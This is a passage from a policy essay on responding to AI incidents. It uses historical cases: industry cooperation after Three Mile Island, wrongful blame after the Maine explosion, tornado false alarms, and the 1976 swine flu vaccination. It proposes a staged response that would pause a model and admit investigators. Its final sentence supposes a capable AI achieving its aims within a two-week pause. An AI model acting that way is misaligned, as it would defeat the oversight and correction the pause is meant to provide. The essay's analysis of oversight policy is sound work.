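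American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, which shows that competitors can agree quickly when one company's accident threatens them all. AI companies have less reason to agree as long as customers respond to an incident by moving to a rival. Antitrust law may also make it risky for them to agree to slow down without the government's permission.

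### Uniting against the wrong target

People can unite quickly against the wrong culprit. In February 1898 an explosion sank the American battleship *Maine* in Havana harbor and killed more than 260 sailors. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, newspapers blamed Spain, and by the end of April the two countries were at war. In 1976 a team led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the explosion had probably come from inside the ship, most likely from a coal fire next to the ammunition. Historians still argue about the cause, but in 1898 it was too uncertain to justify a war.

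An unexplained AI attack could have the same result, because it would be easier to rally people against a familiar rival than against software that belongs to nobody. Anyone who wanted a war could also blame an AI accident on the enemy, or blame their own attack on a runaway AI.

Mass job loss already seems to turn people against immigrants rather than automation. Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz ran 12 studies, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*. In data from the United States and Europe between 1986 and 2017, people who thought automation was bad for workers also tended to have more negative views of immigrants. In one experiment, participants who had to choose which workers an imaginary company should lay off picked a larger share of immigrants if the company was replacing people with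 technology than if it was restructuring.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that people blame immigrants partly because they don't know that machines took the jobs. If so, telling them should reduce the blame. The political scientist Baobao Zhang tested this in three studies and found that evidence about automation didn't change people's views on immigration or trade, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Learning the real cause may therefore do little to change the views of people who already blame someone else.

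*Let Man Have Dominion*, a large survey experiment, found that people who felt automation threatened their status became more supportive of restricting both immigration and technology. A politician could use this sense of threat to win votes for limits on AI, but the same campaign would set people against each other.

### What false alarms cost

Most alerts from a sensitive alarm for a rare danger will be false. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 1,000 suspicious incidents are the start of something serious, and that an alarm detects 9 of those 10 but also goes off for 5% of the harmless ones. It will go off about 58 times, and about 49 of those alerts will be false. Responding to every alert is worthwhile only if it prevents, in each serious case detected, at least six and a half times as much harm as one response causes.

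False alarms also affect how people respond to the next warning. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, probably because people there were slower to take shelter. This finding is better evidence for the Lemoine effect than the story about Lemoine himself, though tornado warnings are far more frequent than AI alarms are likely to be.

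A false alarm does more harm when it prompts a large response. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and the US government decided to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease in about one in 100,000 recipients, and the government stopped the program after ten weeks. Officials had reason to be afraid, since a flu pandemic had killed tens of millions of people in 1918. But when they decided to make the vaccine, they also committed to giving it to everyone. They could have stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread.

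Governments could separate the two decisions for AI as well. After the first alarm, a developer might have to preserve its records, pause the model involved and let outside investigators in for two weeks. If the alarm proved false, the company would lose some time and money, but few others would be affected. More drastic steps, such as closing data centers or cutting network connections, would need further evidence. This approach is weak because a capable AI might achieve its aims in less than two weeks.
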